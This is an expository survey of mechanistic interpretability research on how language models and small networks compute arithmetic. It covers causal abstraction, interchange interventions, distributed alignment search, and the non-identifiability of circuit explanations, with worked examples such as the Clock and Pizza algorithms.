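Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied how Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. They kept only problems that the model answered correctly, and used interchange interventions to find which components affected the answers. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is the score of the whole model and 0 is the score with every component replaced by its average. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

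The researchers then looked at when these neurons were active. One neuron that contributes to the answer for "226 − 68 =" responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to odd or even numbers, or to particular remainders. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and did less damage to other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with each problem relying on several rules.

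Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how a model represents numbers. They studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of them right. They found that they could approximate the vector for a number a by

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C turns these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. The first value places numbers along a line and the others place them on circles, which together make a generalised helix.

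Addition then becomes rotation. On the circle with period 10, where only the last digit matters, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The smaller period is still useful because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on its circle, compared with only 3.6 degrees on the larger period's circle, where a little noise could confuse them. However, 85 and 95 share a position on the circle with period 10. Together, the two circles give a rough size and an exact last digit, much the same combination as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

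To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced the vector for the first number with the helix formula's value for a different number. This raised the logit of the new correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted that number's real vector. They concluded that attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. When they held all but about 1% of the neurons at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. It kept roughly 75% of that performance when they also replaced the inputs of the remaining neurons with values from fitted waves.

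They suspect that the MLPs perform the rotation using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation in the network. They also say that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble". The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The figures from the two studies are compatible. A circuit faithfulness of 0.96 shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but it would be just as high if those components implemented the Clock algorithm. The 75% shows that waves describe the neurons' inputs fairly well, which would also be true if the neurons implemented rules about last digits. Many of the disagreements are differences in terminology. For example, a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in one study's terms and a detector for one position on the period-10 circle in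 the other's.

Ameisen and colleagues also found the accounts largely complementary. Many of the features they identified act like the heuristics, and the high- and low-precision routes resemble the circles. They add that the heuristics are connected in stages, forming a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag. But some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, have no simple description as waves. Nikankin and colleagues had similarly objected that earlier work on waves gave only a partial view of arithmetic. The helix also did worse than a general-purpose approximation of the same size on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5. It may describe addition well without fully explaining how models handle numbers.

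### A later test with months and weekdays

Disagreement remains about the order of the computation. In a bag of heuristics, many neurons independently make the answer more likely, while the Clock first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

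To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could in principle move six places round. The researchers showed this by transferring part of the model's internal state from a month question to an addition problem. The model then gave the sum that the month question implied, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting a variant in which it answered 114. It never answered with a month. Even when the model had got a month question wrong, the transfer often showed that it had computed the correct sum and failed only when converting it to a month.

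Changing values at different layers shows the order of these stages. Just before the MLP in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could change the starting month inside the network and get the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, because the model had already combined the month with the number to be added. From there on, they could get the predicted answer by changing the result instead. The circle of twelve months did not reliably appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

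They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model reuses for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Different groups of these neurons compute the sum on circles with different periods, such as 2, 5 or 10. This is the best evidence so far that the heuristics and the helix partly describe the same mechanism. Like a heuristic, a single group gives only partial information about the sum, because on a circle with period 5, the number 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19. Together, the groups produce a sum that later layers use, as in the Clock.

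The match is incomplete. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving it along these circles only when they amplified the signal tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the network also carry the answer. The models in all these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current frontier models may add numbers differently.

### What order the steps come in

The computation itself is still definite despite these findings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, both routes run, so there is no need to choose one as the real one. Problems arise when someone tries to describe the computation as a list of steps.

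Suppose each of the two main routes has three steps: register the relevant property of the two numbers, look up the combination, and arrive at a property of the sum. The steps within a route have to stay in order, but neither route depends on the other, so the six steps can be listed in 20 different orders that respect every dependency. A list that starts with the last digit is as faithful as one that starts with the size.

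Layer order determines when each operation happens, since layer 10 always runs before layer 11. But an operation in an earlier layer is a step towards a later one only if it influences the later one. A list of operations sorted by layer would therefore show their timing correctly but mislead readers about which operations led to which.

Even the number of steps depends on how the researcher divides up the network. For a prompt asking for an analogy between capitals and countries, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with their cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer path is shorter because that transcoder merges repetitions of a feature into one. The researchers admit that merging can hide something real, for instance if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other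 over several layers, but for other purposes seven successive copies of "Copenhagen" count as one step.

An explanation can still get the order wrong when one step depends on another. Llama-3.1-8B finds 14 before it finds February, so an explanation that reversed the two would be false. An explanation that described the model as counting around a circle of twelve months would also be false. But an explanation of 36 + 59 can mention the sum's last digit before its size without being wrong, as long as it doesn't say that the model worked out the size from the last digit.

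## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Someone who says that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6, then converting 14 to February, is attributing an algorithm to it. The network's weights aren't labeled "sum" or "month", so we need a definition of implementing an algorithm to determine whether the claim is true. The most developed definition is causal abstraction, under which a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

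Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explained the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The researcher picks a part of the network that might hold the first sum and makes an interchange intervention on it, patching its values from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A common alternative is to train a separate model, called a probe, to read the sum off the network's internal values. But a probe can succeed with information the network never uses, whereas replacing unused values would not change the output.

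### Causal models and the matching condition

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit for a task that psychologists have given to young children and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs stand in the same relation. Two identical shapes and two identical faces get a "yes", and so do two different shapes and two different faces. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, which are each 0 or 1, and three rules:

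B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

C is the answer, with 1 for "yes".

An intervention fixes a variable's value, overriding its rule, and the rest of the model runs as usual. For example, if all four inputs are 1, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. Fixing B₂ at 0 changes C to 0 even though the inputs are the same. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the values of its neurons, and its weights determine the rules.

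Comparing a network L with an algorithm H takes two translations. The alignment map, τ, turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. A second function, ω, pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting state. On the right, the researcher makes the matching intervention on the algorithm and runs that. The two results have to be identical.

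In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and neurons outside these groups are not part of the comparison. Several related versions exist, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not agreed on when to use each.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small network that implements this circuit. Its neurons use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

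h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Their sum, p = h₁ + h₂, is therefore 0 for "same" and 1 for "different", and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output neuron adds these up with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

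y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The last row depends on the minus signs. With weights of +0.99, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly output "no".

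The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way, and y to C. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), so p is 0, q is 1, and y is 0.01, which means "no". An input that begins (1, 0) would give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Inserting those two values changes the hidden layer to (1, 0, 1, 0), so p and q are both 1. The sum inside the last ReLU is then −1.98, so y is 0 and the answer becomes "yes".

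In the circuit, (1, 1, 1, 0) gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C is 0, which also means "no". An input that begins (1, 0) gives B₁ = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 for the first input makes it equal to B₂, so C becomes 1, or "yes". The network's output matches the circuit's both before and after the intervention.

### Scoring the match

A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This example has 16 inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose one input to run and one to take h₁ and h₂ from. The network's answer depends only on p and q, so it agrees with the circuit all 256 times, and the IIA is 1.

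The score depends on the alignment as well as on the network and the algorithm. Suppose a researcher had assigned only h₁ to B₁. Since h₁ is 0 for the pair (0, 1), it misses half of the cases in which the first pair differs. Only 176 of the 256 interventions would match, giving an IIA of 0.69, although the network implements the circuit perfectly. A low score may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong alignment.

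A score of 0.69 is only 0.19 higher than a researcher would get by leaving the network untouched. That baseline is 0.5 because in half of the 256 combinations, both inputs have the same value of B₁, so the circuit's answer doesn't change.

### Why trained networks need new coordinates

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of their network so that each pair had its own neurons. In trained networks, features usually share neurons.

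Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1) the sum is 0.60, so the answer is "false". If h₁ held the first input, replacing h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". But the sum rises only to 1.54, and the answer is still "false".

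Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees solves the problem because the two new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. The researcher replaces the first coordinate, rotates the result forward and runs the rest of the network. The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is "true". The first test failed on the same network only because it treated single neurons as the variables.

For a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. It starts with an arbitrary rotation R and repeats the following steps:

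1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of hidden values with R.
2. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching intervention, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

The method never changes the network's weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates, some of which are set aside for activity irrelevant to the behaviour. At first, researchers had to find the number of coordinates each variable needed by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, changed the method so that it learns this number.

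Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the same-relation task, using random vectors as the objects. In the first layer, the circuit with both comparisons reached an IIA of 1.00 in the best setting. Without rotation, the best alignment found by searching over groups of neurons scored 0.60, and the alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. In the third layer, even the learned alignments scored about 0.5, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

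Another algorithm stores only the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step. It also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA never rose above 0.55. Interventions can therefore distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs, which is the main advantage of causal abstraction over behavioural tests.

### False matches

A learned alignment can also match an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the search to untrained networks, which did no better than chance on the same-relation task. The search found nothing in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was far more random structure to fit.

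In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in trained language models. They imagine a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but can't affect anything the model does, because it has no outgoing connections.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the gender neuron's value, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The value that controls the verb, n, is −0.5 for both of these singular subjects, and a positive n produces "are". Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives one that follows g + n and another that follows g − n. For "man", g + n is −1.5 and g − n is −0.5. For "woman", g + n is 0.5. If a researcher inserts that 0.5 into the run on "man" and leaves g − n alone, g becomes 0 and n becomes 0.5, so the model writes "are". The rotation created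 this connection between gender and the verb, but the result makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. They found one for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gives 91 for 27 + 64, which involves a carry. A successful intervention inserts the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 and changes the answer to 81. Rotations alone could not reliably produce such results, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

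Yet when the researchers ablated the two-dimensional region that this map found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random regions of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The model apparently does not need the mapped region to add, although Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide its importance. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient. An alignment is more convincing if ablating the region also makes the model worse at the task.

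### Approximate abstraction

Networks trained on complicated tasks rarely match a simple algorithm on every intervention, so researchers need a way to measure how closely they match. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures the distance between the network and the algorithm. The algorithm is an approximate abstraction of the network if that distance is at most a chosen tolerance, α. The definition doesn't specify which distance to use, and whether an algorithm qualifies can depend on that choice.

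Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the example of approximating addition with an algorithm that only handles multiples of 10. To add 36 and 59, it rounds both down and gets 30 + 50 = 80. The true sum, 95, rounds down to 90, so the algorithm is off by 10. This happens whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible combinations. Its average error is therefore 4.5, its largest error is 10, and it is exactly right 55% of the time. IIA is a measure of the last kind, since it is the proportion of interventions that match.

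Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average, so it doesn't show where the mismatches are. An algorithm with an IIA of 0.99 might fail to match the network on scattered inputs, or every time on one rare kind of input. The second case is much worse for anyone relying on the explanation for that kind of input. Using the largest error instead of the average would expose this failure, but it would also reject an algorithm for a single exception.

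Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the less exact algorithm can sometimes be the better explanation. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. A simple algorithm for comparing objects does not quite match the network. A longer algorithm with a special rule for that pair matches it perfectly, so strictly speaking, the network implements the longer one.

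But if the longer algorithm is the standard, the network made no error at the first step, since it followed its special rule. The task alone shows that the final answer is wrong, but we can say the network got the first pair wrong only if we describe it as carrying out the simple circuit imperfectly. Many philosophers hold that an internal state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. On that view, an account of what a network represents has to allow for some mismatch.

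A simpler algorithm may also predict new cases better. A child who has learned to compare relations between shapes and faces should be able to do the same with arrows, which the simple circuit predicts and a list of special rules doesn't. Still, a researcher could defend any algorithm by calling every mismatch an error. Calling a mismatch an error therefore requires separate evidence, such as evidence that the rest of the system tends to correct it or that the simple algorithm predicts new cases well.

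### Different grains of the same process

More than one description can be an exact abstraction of the same network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that three operations are enough to turn a detailed model into a coarser one: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Turning the small network above into the circuit takes all three. The circuit drops the second hidden layer, merges h₁ and h₂ into B₁, and treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "different". It therefore no longer shows which object had the larger number, but everything it retains is correct.

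An abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original, for the interventions that both translations cover. Assembly code, for example, is a coarser description of what computer hardware does with individual bits.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly passes along a list and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3 on the first pass and 1, 2, 3 on the second. One description includes every comparison and swap, another gives only the list after each pass, and a third gives only the sorted result. All three are compatible, because the second and third each only leave out detail from the one before.

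The results for the trained networks fit this pattern. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested an algorithm that has a variable for only the first comparison and handles the second pair in the last step. It reached an IIA of 0.99. This is not evidence against the circuit with both comparisons, because removing B₂ from that circuit gives exactly this algorithm.

The matching condition does not determine how detailed an interpretation should be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and at the other extreme, a table of inputs and outputs would count as an interpretation of any network. How much detail to include depends on what someone wants to know. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything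 red. If the target is crimson, "it pecked because the target was crimson" suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. "Because it was red" is less detailed but better explains what would have changed the bird's behavior.

### Rival algorithms at the same grain

Two accounts of the same network can also contradict each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same-relation task, with as many variables as the first. It checks the first pair and stores the result in D₁, but never uses that result. D₂ computes the whole answer from the four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂.

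Both circuits always give the right answer, and neither is a less detailed version of the other. They differ in whether the check on the first pair affects the answer. Setting B₁ to a different value changes C, whereas setting D₁ to a different value has no effect. In the small network, replacing h₁ and h₂ changed "no" to "yes", so those neurons behave like B₁, not D₁. Once the researcher specifies which part of the network holds the variable, at most one of these two accounts can be right.

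The conflict is less clear if the alignment map can recombine variables freely. A new variable that is 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal always has the same value as B₂, so the second circuit can be rewritten as the first. To imitate fixing B₁ at 0, one has to fix D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that gives 1 only when the second pair differs. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, but they doubt that it explains much. If the map is unrestricted, practically any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Several algorithms can fit one network in practice too, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found for a single small network.

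Conflicting accounts can pass even without any recombining. For example, suppose a network copies three numbers into three hidden neurons and then adds them all at once. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) but give the first two neurons their values from (4, 5, 9), it outputs 12, as would an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third. If we replace the last two neurons' values instead, it outputs 15, as would an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first. Both algorithms have an IIA of 1, but the network follows neither, because it never adds just two of the numbers.

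The tests establish less than the algorithms imply. They show that the first two neurons determine the sum of the first two numbers, and that only that sum matters to the output, but not that the network has already calculated it.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for this by trying to split each aligned region into separate parts for the items being related. They had aligned a region of BERT, an older language model, with the question of whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", and the IIA was 1.00. But a second rotation divided the region into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The region was therefore storing the two words, and gave no evidence that BERT had already computed how they were related. In the networks trained on the same-relation task, the same kind of split scored no better than chance, so those networks had already compared the objects by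 that point.

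## Counting the valid explanations of small networks

A network that adds three numbers in a single step can pass the interchange tests for two conflicting algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues measured how common such cases are. They trained networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

Identifiability is an idea from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they are not identifiable, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 6 and 4. If we also know that the first is larger by 2, they must be 6 and 4. By analogy, explanations of a network are identifiable if exactly one explanation meets a fixed set of criteria.

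Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification, so a coarse and a detailed description of one process would not count as conflicting. Under their definition, two explanations were incompatible if they described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Two ways to search

Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did with the heads that produce "Mary". Or they can propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network, as in the work on causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. More than one combination of logic gates does this. Two examples are:

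(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the same answer for every input but use different steps. The first formula's intermediate values, "A or B" and "A and B", are each the same for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a system using that formula loses the information about which input was 1, while a system using the second formula keeps that information.

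The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the circuit-first search, the researchers removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, ran what was left, and found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that matched each neuron's values. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

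For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two formulas. A mapping specifies which neurons hold each of a formula's intermediate values and which of their activations count as 0 or 1. A mapping is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy is 1, and the researchers left out any perfect mapping that a larger one contained. Both formulas fitted, and together they had 159 of these "perfect minimal mappings".

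### What the counts include

These figures overstate how many different explanations the network has. The appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, which show why. One neuron in that circuit has a low value when both inputs are 1, a middle value when only one is, and a high value when neither is. Because the method treats every neuron as a logic gate with two values, the analyst has to count the middle value as either high or low. The neuron computes "not both" if the middle value counts as high and "neither" if it counts as low. Both interpretations are valid, but a single description, "this neuron tracks how many inputs are 1", would cover them.

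The 24 readings contain only six different ways of drawing these lines. Each appears four times with different gates, whose outputs differ only for combinations that never occur. For instance, a later neuron computes "not both, or neither" in one reading and copies "not both" in another. These could differ only if "neither" were true and "not both" false, which no input can cause. An intervention could force that combination and distinguish the gates, but the test for valid readings did not include one.

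The algorithm-first results for the same network also contain fewer distinct explanations than the raw count suggests. Of 56 possible formulas, four had perfect mappings. Two of these, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not (both or neither)", used the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two were also a pair of this kind. In them, the network works out XOR and then redundantly checks the result against "A or B" again. The two pairs still disagree about whether the network makes this check, but this is a much smaller disagreement than a choice among four algorithms.

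### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

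Results from networks trained on XOR may not apply to language models. A network with one trivial task has many components it does not need, while a language model has to fit a vast number of tasks into the same weights, which could reduce the number of valid explanations. The paper gives some support for this. When the researchers trained networks three neurons wide on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. But a language model also has vastly more components, which could increase the number of explanations, and the experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

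Improving training by adding noise to the inputs still left many explanations. It reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

For a more realistic task, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by several layers of three. They could not list all of its circuits, so they searched only the small final layers, using the values the earlier layers passed on as inputs. These final layers had 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it, so the whole network has at least that many.

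The researchers conclude that the problem does not seem to disappear as networks get larger. Their evidence is weak, because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, and they counted circuits without interpreting them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

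Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the valid explanations to one in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

A follow-up, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), gives a case where choosing the smallest circuit does not yield a single explanation. A model copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Ablating B by setting it to 0 does not change the output, because A still carries the input, and the same is true of ablating A while keeping B. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" therefore reproduce the model perfectly. The first two are equally small, and since A and B are interchangeable, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

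Interventions show which circuit matches the model. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1. The circuit with B alone predicts 0, because A isn't part of it. The circuit with A alone fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly in both cases, and a researcher who accepted only the smallest circuit would have rejected it.

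More tests of this kind can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. In the XOR networks, several formulas passed even the interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the usual accuracy score is looser than full causal abstraction, which would also require an account of the parts an explanation leaves out. Their counts therefore measure how permissive the current criteria are. They don't show that a network runs thousands of processes, or that there is no fact about which one it runs. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, someone who believes in a single true algorithm still needs evidence that identifies it.

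### Different networks, different algorithms

Sometimes explanations differ because they describe different networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. As with the retrained attention models, each network could still have a single true explanation.

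The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on this task turned addition into rotation around a circle. This is the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in language models. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a clock with 59 numbers. A network with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock, but one whose attention always gave both numbers the same weight used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

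The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies towards 2 o'clock. 6 and 10 add up to 16, which is also 4 on the clock, and their midpoint lies on the same line, towards 8 o'clock. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The sum of 5 and 11 is also 4, but their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time when the researchers left it a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

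The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The Pizza's extra factor shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. So the full set of scores can distinguish two algorithms even when both always choose the right answer.

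Later researchers doubted that the Clock network was different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the original trained networks and studied all the neurons for one circle together instead of one by one. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what adding the two points would produce. They concluded that both networks implement the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally.

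*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out one general plan. It compares the networks' method to finding a number from its remainders. The only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

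However, Zhong and colleagues measured that the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in one network and much less in the other. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on the level of description. Neither view implies that a particular network has two conflicting processes.

### One kind of network, rival accounts

The dispute over permutations is closer to the original question because researchers gave conflicting accounts of the same kind of network. The network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and has to name the one reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes this as completing a multiplication table with 120 rows and 120 columns.

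Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues copied the setup exactly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in one trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They found instead that the neurons responded to cosets, which are sets of related reorderings, such as all those that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

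Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined reordering moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves that object to some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to place 1, so the object ends up in place 1 only if k and j are the same. Each place has a different value: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron receives the value for j and the negative of the value for k, which cancel exactly when the places match. Enough checks of this kind identify the combined reordering.

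If this account is right, only whether a neuron's total is zero matters. But ReLU loses some of this information because it also turns negative totals into zero. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that makes negative totals positive, the networks' average error, already tiny, fell by a factor of several million, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

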